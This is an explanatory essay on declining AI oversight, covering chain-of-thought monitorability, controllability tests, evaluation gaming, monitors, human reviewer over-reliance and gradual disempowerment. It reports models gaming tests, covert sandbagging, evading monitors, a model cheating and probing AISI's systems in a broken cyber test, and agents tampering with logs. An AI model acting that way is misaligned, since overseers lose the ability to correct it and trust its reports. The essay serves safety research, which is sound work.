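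The reasoning that models write out has also become less informative. AISI found that Astra reasons in a compressed style, with more phrases whose meaning is unclear, although a reader can generally follow it. Outsiders often have to rely on summaries of the reasoning, and in AISI's tests up to 80% of these were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. This is an access problem that OpenAI could presumably fix.

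OpenAI's own tests suggest the same. They use a suite from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan et al., 2025). One model performs a task, a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did, such as whether it cheated, and the testers compare the answer with the truth. The score is the share of true cases that the monitor catches, multiplied by the share of innocent cases that it clears. A monitor that flags everything scores zero because it clears no innocent cases.

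When the monitor could read only the reasoning, Astra scored below GPT-5.6 Sol for most lengths of reasoning. OpenAI attributes most of the gap to Astra writing less reasoning, and sometimes almost none. The gap mostly closed with longer reasoning, except in two test environments. In those, a change OpenAI had planted in the task shifted Astra's answers, but the reasoning gave a rationale that looked unrelated to the change.

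Recent models also evade monitors more successfully than earlier ones did when testers instruct them to try.

AISI produced both the forecast and the December measurements, with the same lead author, so outside evidence is valuable. Some comes from companies with little commercial reason to volunteer it. OpenAI states that Astra's monitorability has decreased, and 凤凰网 reports a similar admission from Google DeepMind about Gemini 4 Argon.

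So far, the forecast has been right about the direction of change in written reasoning, but its prediction about latent reasoning has not yet been confirmed. Digi24's *AI devine tot mai greu de supravegheat*, a Romanian news report, relays a claim by The Information that a new technique may have made Astra's reasoning less transparent. OpenAI disputes the claim. It accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, but denies that it intended this or that the reasoning has moved into a hidden layer.

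### How well models control their reasoning text

A model that can control what appears in its chain of thought could leave out whatever a monitor is looking for. Researchers call this ability controllability, and a low score is good for oversight.

In March 2026 OpenAI published *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, a study with three universities. It introduced a suite of more than 13,000 tasks, each of which pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning. For example, a model may have to answer a genetics question without writing "chromosome" in its chain of thought. The score is the percentage of chains of thought that follow the instruction. Among 13 models, no current frontier model scored above 15.4%, and the lowest score was 0.1%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* describes a case in which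 GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the term "XOR", used it, wrote "Oops I wrote 'XOR' in analysis already", and then used it four more times.

Six months later the picture had changed, though the published scores are not all comparable:

| Test | Length of reasoning | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's study of 13 models, March 2026 | Varies by model | 0.1–15.4% for current frontier models |
| OpenAI's result for GPT-5.4 Thinking | 10,000 characters | 0.3% |
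| OpenAI's Astra system card, September 2026 | 750–1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, GPT-6 Astra 60.9% |
| AISI's separate test, September 2026 | Varies | GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, GPT-6 Astra 93% |

The difference between the March maximum of 15.4% and Astra's 60.9% does not establish a fourfold rise in control, because shorter reasoning could account for part of it. Longer reasoning is harder to control, Astra tends to write less than its predecessors, and the March scores do not adjust for length. The GPT-5.4 figure has the same problem, since 10,000 characters is very roughly 2,500 tokens, about twice the length that OpenAI used for Astra.

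The Decoder reports a score of 36.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, higher than the maximum OpenAI gave in March. Business Standard's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the 13 models, but OpenAI evidently left it out of the range because it was no longer a current frontier model. Models therefore had some control over their reasoning before Astra.

The three figures in the system card are comparable because OpenAI used the same kinds of questions and instructions and the same range of lengths. They rise steeply from model to model. AISI's test also shows a rise, but its scores are much higher. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 16.1% on OpenAI's test and 48% on AISI's, so a single score means little unless the reader knows which test produced it.

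The instructions in OpenAI's suite are also only a proxy for the real worry, which is that a model might hide something from its monitors. Astra was following an instruction, not hiding anything, when it wrote a physics calculation in alternating capital and small letters. But if the measure is an early warning, as OpenAI describes it, that warning has now come.

### How training affects the reasoning

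In the March study, OpenAI also tested two families of open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters for anyone to use. Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better, though the effect tapered off at larger sizes. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns a higher score, reduced this control. One small model's controllability fell more than tenfold during such training.

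These results do not explain why Astra's score rose so steeply. OpenAI wrote in March that it did not yet know why controllability was low, or whether it would stay low as models became more capable.

Monitorability could also decline without any rise in control. One cause OpenAI names is direct optimization pressure on the chain of thought, which means rewarding or penalizing a model for what it writes there.

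Suppose a developer penalizes a model whenever it writes about taking a shortcut. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them, and its written reasoning would look cleaner in both cases.

### Evaluation gaming

Evaluation gaming occurs when a model recognizes that it is being tested and behaves differently as a result. A model that notices a test but behaves as it would have anyway is not gaming it. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the Astra system card, using "metagaming" for reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model, and "oversight gaming" for acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the result's intended meaning.

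AI models now commonly recognize when they are being evaluated. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网, and Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. In November, OpenAI reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. These findings do not measure how often the models behaved differently as a result.

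Tests can understate how often a model misbehaves if the model behaves better when it recognizes them. Suppose a model misbehaves in 5% of real cases but never when it recognizes a test, and that it recognizes 90% of tests. Testers will then observe misbehavior in 10% × 5% = 0.5% of cases, a tenth of the true rate. If the next model recognizes 98% of tests but otherwise behaves the same, the observed rate falls to 0.1%. The developer could report a fivefold improvement even though behavior in real use had not changed.

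A model could also game tests by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging, to look less capable and therefore less dangerous than it is. OpenAI concluded that it would probably be unable to reliably catch Astra if the model tried to sandbag covertly.

The trends make each other worse. Researchers often detect evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought, so a model that writes out less of its reasoning, or words it more carefully, will seem less aware of tests. AISI's interviewees disagreed about how much researchers can learn from honeypots, which are staged scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. A clean result is weaker evidence of good behavior if the model could tell that the scenario was staged.

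### What monitors still catch

In most of OpenAI's sabotage tests, a monitor that could see both Astra's reasoning and its actions still caught nearly every attempt. Astra was easier to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol from its actions alone, partly because it more openly acknowledged what had influenced its answers. In one test, however, the reason was that Astra was worse at concealing what it had done.

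Some misbehavior is also hard to miss. AISI once misconfigured a cyber test, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and even ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but caused no damage. AISI cautions that its monitor for counting cheating attempts may miss some, so its counts are lower bounds.

Longer reasoning is also easier to monitor. 凤凰网 reports that recent models still struggle to keep forbidden content out of reasoning that is tens of thousands of words long. OpenAI found no sign that Astra can conceal complex reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. When a task was hard enough to need written reasoning, a monitor with full access always noticed that Astra was working on it. OpenAI infers that the risk may largely be limited to misbehavior simple enough to carry out without a chain of thought.

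This is probably the best argument against alarm, but the more a model can do without writing out its reasoning, the more it could do unseen. AISI's measurements suggest that this ability grew a lot in 2026.

Some measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behavior matches what its developers intend, have improved too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a test with a difficult or impossible task, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and Astra never did. If models are less likely to attempt misbehavior, their ability to hide it poses less of a risk.

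A halving of flags could mean that the model behaves better or that it leaves less evidence. The score of zero creates the same uncertainty about recognized tests. A few days after publication, OpenAI added a note to the system card saying that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Both improvements may well be real, but they become harder to confirm as monitorability declines.

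Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and expects that chain-of-thought monitoring already has little value where it matters most, or soon will. Present evidence does not support the claim that it already has little value there. According to 凤凰网, when OpenAI's agents tried to tamper with their own logs or weaken internal monitoring, their reasoning remained transparent, and METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

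However, a monitor can catch an action without anyone stopping it. OpenAI's live system sometimes gave sabotage attempts too low a priority to page its security team. In June, Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reported that OpenAI monitored about 99.9% of its internal coding traffic, but with a delay of around 30 minutes. By September, OpenAI had introduced monitoring that can page people who are able to stop the work, although they may still misjudge what they see.

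### What could preserve oversight

The least demanding proposal is to measure monitorability and publish the results. AISI observes that developers do not routinely track many of the relevant properties, so some loss of monitorability could go unnoticed. *Loss of Oversight* recommends that developers state which properties their safety claims rely on and forecast whether those properties will last, so that a safety argument does not stop holding without anyone noticing.

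Part of this is already happening. We can see the rise only because OpenAI began reporting controllability with GPT-5.4 Thinking. In the Astra system card, OpenAI also committed not to accept further degradation beyond a limit unless it has new ways to demonstrate alignment, and promised to explain its approach later.

Testing takes time and access to the models. AISI did not finish testing Astra as an agent before the September release, so it made no claim about the model's overall monitorability. Companies may also be reluctant to reveal how their models work. Redwood Research, a safety research group, has proposed a partial solution. Developers would report the "opaque serial depth" of their models, roughly how long a chain of computation can run without passing through readable text. Outside evaluators would verify the reports by interviewing employees, without seeing the architecture.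 Employees could also blow the whistle to the evaluators. The reports would also cover internal prototypes that are at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier.

A second measure is to leave a model's reasoning out of training, so that the model isn't rewarded for making it look good. OpenAI has committed to doing this for its frontier reasoning models, and it requires no new technology.

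Process supervision, in which developers grade the steps of a model's reasoning as well as its final answer, may improve safety, but it can conflict with the rule against training the chain of thought directly. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, allows that future research might favor process supervision even at the expense of monitorability. The rule also would not prevent monitorability from declining for other reasons, such as models becoming able to do more without writing out their reasoning.

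Developers can also make models easier to monitor by using more computing power. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasons at length can match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run. Giving the monitor more time to think also helps, as does asking the model follow-up questions and letting the monitor read the reasoning behind its replies. Companies can use all of these methods now, but those that do have higher costs than competitors that don't.

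A more ambitious approach is to read a model's internal states directly. The simplest tool for this is a linear probe. Researchers record a model's activations on contrasting examples, such as honest and deceptive answers, and find the weighted sum of these activations that best separates the two groups. They can then compute the same sum while the model is working and raise an alert if it crosses a threshold. A probe takes little compute to run and does not depend on what the model writes, but it needs good training examples and may miss kinds of deception that they don't include.

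According to Taylor, developers have started using simple probes in some of their products, but more advanced methods are still experimental and not ready for broad safety-critical use. Training models to confess their misbehavior is also mostly at an early stage. Many of the experts thought it could become a central part of oversight with enough effort, but they disagreed about whether honesty learned in training would carry over to real use.

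Further training could also weaken internal methods such as probes, because they work best when a model represents the world in concepts that people recognize, and training could change those concepts. Taylor recommends measuring how much the concepts drift during training and whether the drift makes probes less effective. These results would be useful before anyone relies on probes instead of the chain of thought.

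## When does human approval stop being real oversight?

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) judges human oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. If a reviewer would approve whatever the system produced, the approval has no effect on harm, even where the law requires human oversight, as Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does for high-risk systems. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do so.

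### How control slips away

Human approval can stop being real oversight without anyone deciding to give up control. Suppose a team of engineers starts using an AI agent to write tests and documentation, and one of them reads everything it produces. The work is good, so after a few months the engineer reads less closely and the team gives the agent harder tasks. The agent writes more code, faster, and the engineers start checking only a sample. They now write little code themselves, so they get less practice at the judgment that reviewing requires, and new recruits may never acquire it. When the agent then proposes a dangerous change, the engineer who reviews it has full authority to refuse but can no longer recognize the danger.

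Each step toward less checking is sensible on its own, because a record of good work is a fair reason for it. But that record comes mostly from ordinary cases, and checking matters most in rare ones.

The AI in this story can be perfectly aligned. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, make this point about a real company. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. Google DeepMind had published one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguing that the model lacked the stealth and the awareness of its own situation that it would need to cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. The reviewers looked for routes to harm that the argument had missed, and one of them, over-reliance, requires neither ability. It runs as follows:

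1. Teams use AI for low-risk work such as code review, unit tests and documentation.
2. The model builds up a history of good work, so teams give it more autonomy and watch it less.
3. They delegate tasks that senior engineers used to do, with supervision at first and then with less and less.
4. The model writes most new software, or runs large parts of the research that produces the next model.

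The reviewers call the result a functional loss of control. Staff no longer understand the system well enough to notice when something goes wrong, and the company's safety measures no longer fit a codebase that nobody fully knows. This may not cause harm by itself, but it weakens the defenses against later mistakes and misaligned models.

Barrett and colleagues consider this highly plausible unless the company has robust oversight. They base that on how organizations in other safety-conscious industries have drifted, not on observation of Google's teams, and they had only limited contact with DeepMind. Their warning is well argued, but we can't judge from it how far any company has drifted.

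A single bad change can cause serious damage. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In both cases the ordinary controls failed to stop the change, even though nobody was hiding anything.

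### Cognitive surrender in the laboratory

Automation bias is the tendency to make mistakes by relying on an automated tool, either by following a wrong recommendation or by missing a problem the tool did not flag. It is hard to detect from agreement alone. Spain's police use a system called VioGén to score the risk of repeat violence in domestic abuse cases. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendation 95% of the time, according to People Managing People's *Who Gets to Disagree With the Model?*. The officers may have been deferring blindly, but if the system were right 95% of the time, perfect reviewers would agree with it just as often. To distinguish the two, experimenters plant errors and observe what people do when the tool is wrong.

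Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, did this in three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants solved seven puzzles in which the answer that comes to mind first is wrong. (In a classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of ten cents for the ball, but the answer is five.)

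The first experiment randomly assigned 359 people in a laboratory to solve puzzles either alone (121 people) or with the option of consulting a chatbot (238 people). Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and a confident wrong answer to others. People working alone got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% right when it was faulty. The difference between 71.0% and 31.5% is equivalent to 0.81 on Cohen's *h*, a measure of the distance between two proportions. Researchers conventionally call 0.8 large.

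Participants opened the chat on about half of the puzzles. When they opened it and the chatbot's answer was wrong, they followed that answer 79.8% of the time. Access to the chatbot also raised their average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, where someone delegates a specific task but keeps control of the reasoning, as with a calculator. The 79.8% figure probably overstates surrender. The chatbot's wrong answers were the intuitive ones, and people working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, so some of those who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake anyway. The experiment also recorded only people's answers, so the lack of scrutiny is an inference. The fall from 45.8% to 31.5%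 is better evidence of harm, because it comes from comparing randomly assigned groups.

The other two experiments tested the effects of time pressure and of incentives combined with feedback. In one, with 485 participants, some had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among people who used the chatbot at least twice, those with the time limit got 12.1% of puzzles right when the chatbot was faulty, compared with 20.4% for those without it, partly because running out of time counted as a wrong answer. In the other, with 450 participants, some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but the regular chatbot users among them still got 84.8% of puzzles right when the chatbot was accurate and only 40.6% when it was not.

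The experiments used puzzles, and the participants were not professionals checking familiar work. Shaw told PsyPost the experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI. Professionals may do better on material they know, or worse after many routine approvals.

The results also help explain why organizations keep relying on AI in this way. In the first experiment, an accurate chatbot raised people's scores by about 25 points and a faulty one lowered them by about 14. On those figures, a chatbot has to be right only about 36% of the time to raise the average. If it were right 95% of the time and people used it in the same way, they would average about 69%, compared with 46% without it. A manager who tracks the average would see a large improvement and could easily miss the worse performance on the 5% of cases the chatbot gets wrong.

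### Loss of skill

Reviewers can surrender their judgment to an AI on the first day. Losing the skill to review takes longer and is harder to reverse, because reviewers who have lost it cannot catch errors even when they try.

The evidence most relevant to oversight comes from medicine, because it concerns trained specialists doing their own jobs. Shaw and Nave cite a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of doctors who use AI during endoscopy, the examination of the inside of the body with a camera. The study indicates that repeatedly deferring to the AI's recommendations can make doctors worse at diagnosis without it.

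A more widely discussed study, by Kosmyna and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab, used EEG to record brain activity over four months. People who used a language model showed weaker connectivity between brain regions than those who worked without AI. But *From cognitive load to cognitive surrender* (maroffo, 2026) rightly notes that 54 participants are too few to draw conclusions from. Lower brain activity could also just mean that the task was easier, as arithmetic is with a calculator.

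Loss of skill is therefore a reasonable worry, though direct evidence for it is limited. Not every lost skill matters. Few sailors can still navigate by the stars, and most are no worse off while they have GPS. For oversight, the skills to protect are those people need to recognize a wrong output and to take over if the system fails. AISI has made overreliance on AI in critical decisions, such as managing energy grids and telecommunications networks, a research priority.

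### Disempowerment in real conversations

People who chat with an AI assistant keep complete formal control, since nothing happens until they act on what it writes. To study how people use that control, Sharma, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and the ACS Research Group analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025 (*Who's in Charge?*, 2026). An AI model rated each conversation for three risks: that the user would come to believe something false, hand over moral judgments, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on personal values.

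Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, which would be 76,000 a day at 100 million conversations a day. Moderate or severe risk appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and about society and culture, and below 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

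In some conversations the assistant wrote complete messages to partners or relatives, and users appeared to send them word for word. Some later expressed regret, saying things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found signs that a user had acted on such a script or plan and regretted it, or something similar, in 0.018% of conversations, and signs of actual false beliefs in 0.048%. These are probably underestimates, because most people don't return to tell a chatbot that its advice went badly.

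The trend over time comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe risk rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. A shift toward more personal subjects explains only part of the rise, because the rates also rose within those subjects. But people choose which conversations to rate, and the kind of people who do so may have changed. Users may also have become more open about their problems. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the rise to any one cause.

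The main sample covers only one week of one company's product and treats each conversation separately, so the researchers could not follow a person who became more dependent over several months. The AI rater was within one severity level of human raters over 95% of the time, but that is a loose standard on a four-level scale. For a category as rare as one in 1,300, even a low false-alarm rate could account for many of the cases.

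Users rated conversations with moderate or severe risk more positively than average. Ratings were much lower when there were signs that someone had acted against their own values. People seem to like handing over a decision until they see the result, so a positive rating is poor evidence that they still control the decision.

### A queue that grows tenfold

Even a skilled and skeptical reviewer has limited time. The DRCF, a forum of British regulators, observes that AI agents work faster than people can check them.

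A hypothetical reviewer has six hours a day to check software changes written by an AI agent. If the agent writes 60 changes a day, each gets six minutes. In this example, 2% of the changes contain a serious error, and a six-minute review catches 80% of those. If the agent's output grows to 600 changes a day, the reviewer can still check only 60 properly, and the other 540 go through without a proper check.

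| Situation | Serious errors per day | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 changes, all reviewed | 1.2 | 0.96 | 0.24 |
| 600 changes, random 60 reviewed | 12 | 0.96 | 11.04 |
| The same, but the AI makes a tenth as many errors per change | 1.2 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| 600 changes, software selects the riskiest 60, which contain 70% of the errors | 12 | 6.72 | 5.28 |

With the same AI, the number of missed errors rises 46-fold. The AI would have to become 46 times as reliable just to bring that number back to its original level.

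The third row is probably the most realistic and also the most misleading. The AI has improved tenfold, yet more than four times as many errors get through as at the start. The reviewer used to find an error almost every day and now finds one about every ten days. As a result, the system looks safer to the reviewer, who also gets less practice at spotting errors.

The reviewer could instead spend 36 seconds on each of the 600 changes. This would catch more errors than a random sample if a quick look finds more than 8% of the errors. But it would also put a person's approval on every change, including those nobody had understood.

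### When a human check makes results worse

Having a person review an AI's answers does not always make them more accurate. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot rejected 7.3% of its correct answers. If the chatbot had been right 99% of the time and people had treated its advice the same way, they would have scored only about 92%, introducing roughly 36 errors for every one they corrected. People might well learn to trust a more accurate system and overrule it less, but then they would also catch fewer of its mistakes.

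Checks also take time. Gaube and colleagues give the example of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in brain scans, where a late diagnosis is a danger. Requiring a senior radiologist to confirm every alert before anyone acts could hurt patients. In Knight Capital's case, orders went out at almost 1,500 a second, too fast for anyone to approve each one.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, treats this trade-off as the real test of control. Its September 2026 report, *Frontier AI Risks: A Practical Way Forward*, lists the loss of meaningful human control among five priority threats, according to Qazinform's *Turing Institute urges action on frontier AI risks*. NDTV quotes the institute as placing the critical threshold at the point where keeping meaningful human authority requires slower decisions or lower measured performance. Beyond that point,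 every performance review will give institutions a reason to remove the human.

That argument is sometimes correct. If errors are frequent, small and easy to reverse, and the AI makes fewer of them than people do, a human check on each decision is mostly a burden. The argument is weaker where a single error could be catastrophic. In the 99% example, the check would be worth having if the errors it caught did more than about 36 times as much damage as the ones it introduced, and a faulty trading program can easily do that much damage. "Measured performance" also covers only what somebody chose to measure. An AI system can get worse when conditions change, and an organization may not notice once nobody there can do the task unaided.

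### Keeping approval meaningful

The first remedy is to limit how many changes each reviewer has to approve, because most other remedies take time that an overloaded reviewer doesn't have. In the example above, the company could hire nine more reviewers, cap the agent at 60 changes a day, or require human approval only for changes that could do serious damage. It could also use software, perhaps an AI monitor, to choose which changes the reviewer sees. That would roughly halve the number of missed errors, but it depends on the software recognizing the dangerous changes, and it would still leave 22 times as many missed errors as before.

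Another approach is to make reviewers think before they approve, for example by asking them to state their reasons. Researchers call these cognitive forcing functions. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) randomly assigned 214 people working with AI-generated plans to one of four conditions, and also asked them how mentally demanding the task was. Organizations could run similar trials on their own approval forms before making them compulsory. However, a reviewer can ask an AI to write the reasons. Requiring reviewers to record a judgment before they see the AI's makes cheating harder, but while this works for a brain scan, it doesn't work for a thousand lines of code that only the AI has written.

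Incentives with immediate feedback have the best experimental support, since they more than doubled the rejection of wrong advice in Shaw and Nave's third experiment. The experiment combined the two, so we can't tell which caused the improvement. But in most jobs, nobody knows straight away whether an approval was right. An organization can get around this by planting known errors in the queue and telling reviewers each time whether they caught them. This also gives it a catch rate, which is the number it most needs and usually lacks. People Managing People suggests an easier first step, which is to pick three workflows, count how often in six months a person went against the AI's recommendation, and read what happened next. If nobody ever did, the authority to disagree may exist only on paper.

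Regular practice without AI should help preserve skills, and it shows whether they are fading. But people working unaided will often do worse. In medicine, a doctor could protect patients by making an unaided diagnosis first and consulting the AI before treatment. There is little direct evidence on how much practice reviewers of AI need.

Gaube and colleagues group the conditions for effective oversight into three kinds. The human conditions are knowledge, skill and motivation. The technical conditions include a reliable system, useful warnings, and information about how the system works and how uncertain it is. The organizational conditions are enough time and resources, and clear responsibilities. Gaube and colleagues also recommend looking beyond single decisions. For example, a radiologist may correct one report, while developers watch for a decline across thousands and a compliance officer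 can demand retraining. A reviewer who sees one case at a time will probably not notice a slow change in the error rate.

The conditions for real oversight depend on one another. The Social Science Research Council, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, found that people can intervene meaningfully in an AI agent's work only if they have enough knowledge, visibility and control. Extra training will not help reviewers who cannot see what the agent did, and even a detailed log is no help if they have only 36 seconds to read it.

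Where an organization cannot meet these conditions, it should stop counting the approval as a safeguard and restrict what the system can do. It could give an agent fewer permissions or allow it to take only actions that people can reverse. An automatic limit on the number of orders is more useful against a runaway trading program than a person with an approval button. Such limits also need testing, including any "kill switch" meant to shut an AI system down. According to Qazinform, the Turing Institute considers the kill switch a metaphor so far, not a proven piece of engineering.

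## Can many small losses of human control become irreversible?

When one organization relies too heavily on AI, people outside it can often correct it. A regulator can demand changes, customers can leave, and journalists can expose mistakes. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, consider what would happen if these people were also losing influence. They call this gradual disempowerment and argue that humanity could permanently lose control of its future this way, even if AI improves only in small steps. They regard that outcome as an existential catastrophe, a term that covers human extinction and any other unrecoverable loss of humanity's potential.

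### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Broken into steps, the argument is:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they depend on people. Some human influence is explicit, as when people vote or choose what to buy. Some comes from what institutions need, since companies need workers and states need taxpayers and soldiers.
2. AI could come to do most of this work better or more cheaply than people, including making decisions and producing culture.
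3. Competition pushes organizations to make the switch, even if the people in charge would rather not.
4. An institution that no longer needs people has less reason to serve them, and they have less leverage over it.
5. Losses of influence in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another.
6. At some point, people can no longer win their influence back.

Competition explains why people would give up influence they want to keep. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates this with an imaginary hammer manufacturer. The owner has known the workers' families for years and does not want to fire anyone. But a competitor buys robots and AI agents that make hammers faster and at far lower cost, and most customers want the cheapest hammer. The owner has to automate too or go out of business. Armies face similar pressure, because a side that waits for human decisions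 may lose to one that doesn't.

The claim about leverage rests mainly on a historical comparison. Jan Kulveit told CBS News that states need their citizens to pay taxes and fight. Kulveit thinks oil states tend to be authoritarian because they can fund themselves without taxing most of their citizens. A government that ran its economy and army on AI might need citizens even less.

The comparison has exceptions. Norway has a lot of oil and is a democracy, although it was one long before it found the oil. Retired people neither work nor fight, but democracies spend heavily on their pensions, partly because retired people vote. These cases are consistent with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, which claims only that dependence is part of the reason institutions serve people. But they suggest that good political institutions can protect people who have little economic leverage, at least if those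 institutions are already in place and other people still have leverage.

People who lose influence in one part of society can normally make up for it in another. Workers with little bargaining power, for example, can vote for stronger labor laws. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could weaken people's influence over the economy, culture and politics together, because economic power shapes the other two, and cultural change affects how people vote and spend. Companies that profit from automation might pay for campaigns against limits on it. AI-written entertainment might make automation seem natural, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies would have little reason to object.

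All of this could happen without any AI system scheming or seizing power. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that it is the baseline outcome even if developers solve alignment. Each user would still have reasons to hand over a little more power, and each transfer would make the next one harder to refuse. Mowshowitz also thinks people would be unlikely to survive for long afterwards, but that claim needs a separate argument.

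*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* questions whether institutions serve people as well today as the argument assumes. If they already serve people badly, there is less to lose. But the mechanisms for noticing and correcting a decline may also work less well than they appear to, so the objection does not make the future look safer.

### Collapse and quiet loss of influence

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) gives a second account of slow catastrophe, with a different ending. It distinguishes "decisive" from "accumulative" risk. Decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, that kills everyone or causes an unrecoverable decline. Many writers on existential risk have had this kind of event in mind, and the philosopher Toby Ord treats a single decisive moment as part of the term's meaning.

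In accumulative risk, many less severe disruptions weaken society's resilience over a long period, until a shock triggers an irreversible collapse. The disruptions come from social risks that researchers already study: unaccountable AI systems and owners, biased decisions, misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use, and political, economic or environmental instability. Kasirzadeh compares them to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually.

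Suppose that years of AI-generated fakes have taught people to distrust official announcements, and that repeated cyberattacks have exhausted the power companies' staff and reserves. Then someone attacks the electricity grid. The country could once have coped with such an attack, but repairs now take much longer and many people ignore the emergency instructions. On Kasirzadeh's account, the attack triggers the collapse, but society cannot recover because of the earlier damage.

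Gradual disempowerment does not require a collapse. The economy could keep growing and elections could continue while their results mattered less and less. Kasirzadeh's account also depends partly on malicious actors such as cyberattackers, whereas the account by Kulveit and colleagues requires only ordinary organizations responding to their usual incentives.

Backup systems, better security and emergency reserves make collapse less likely, but they do little to preserve people's influence. A highly automated society might be very resilient because its AI systems could repair damage without human help. The two dangers can also combine, since people who no longer know how to run essential services will be less able to cope if the AI fails.

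### RAND's model of decisive coalitions

Both accounts involve a threshold that nobody knows how to locate. Moon and Boudreaux (2026) try to make the loss of influence measurable in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*. Alvin Moon is a mathematician and Benjamin Boudreaux a policy researcher at RAND, an American research organization. Their model uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn their members' preferences into joint decisions.

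The central concept is a decisive coalition, a group whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would stop being decisive after losing any one member. The model has three metrics:

- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups have the power to settle decisions;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are people and how many are AI systems.

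A hypothetical five-member committee shows how the counting works. It decides by majority vote, so any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, and there are ten such coalitions. Suppose AI systems replace the human members one at a time, each with a full vote.

| People replaced | All-human minimal coalitions | Mixed | All-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
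| 3 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

With *h* people on the five-member committee, the number of three-person groups that can settle a decision without an AI vote is *h*(*h* − 1)(*h* − 2)/6. Replacing the first person with an AI system reduces that number from ten to four, although people still hold four of the five seats. After the second replacement, people still have a majority, but they can settle a decision without an AI vote only if all three of them agree. After the third, the three AI systems can outvote the two people whenever the systems all agree.

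The number of human seats falls by one each time, and the minimal coalition size stays at three throughout. Neither number measures how quickly people lose the ability to decide by themselves, which is a good reason to track the composition of coalitions as well as their size.

### Three ways to lose influence

Moon and Boudreaux identify three pathways by which AI reduces human agency. The committee example shows AI enfranchisement, in which AI systems join the groups that make decisions. In human disenfranchisement, fewer people take part in decisions. Suppose the committee shrank from five people to three because software had taken over most of its work, but no AI gained a vote. The minimal coalition size would fall from three to two, and the number of minimal coalitions from ten to three.

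The third pathway is AI agenda control, in which AI systems shape the options people can choose from. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls it the most subtle of the three, because people never learn about the options the AI left out. Suppose the five-person committee is awarding a grant, and an AI system reduces 40 applications to a shortlist of five. All ten minimal coalitions are still human, but none can choose any of the other 35 applicants.

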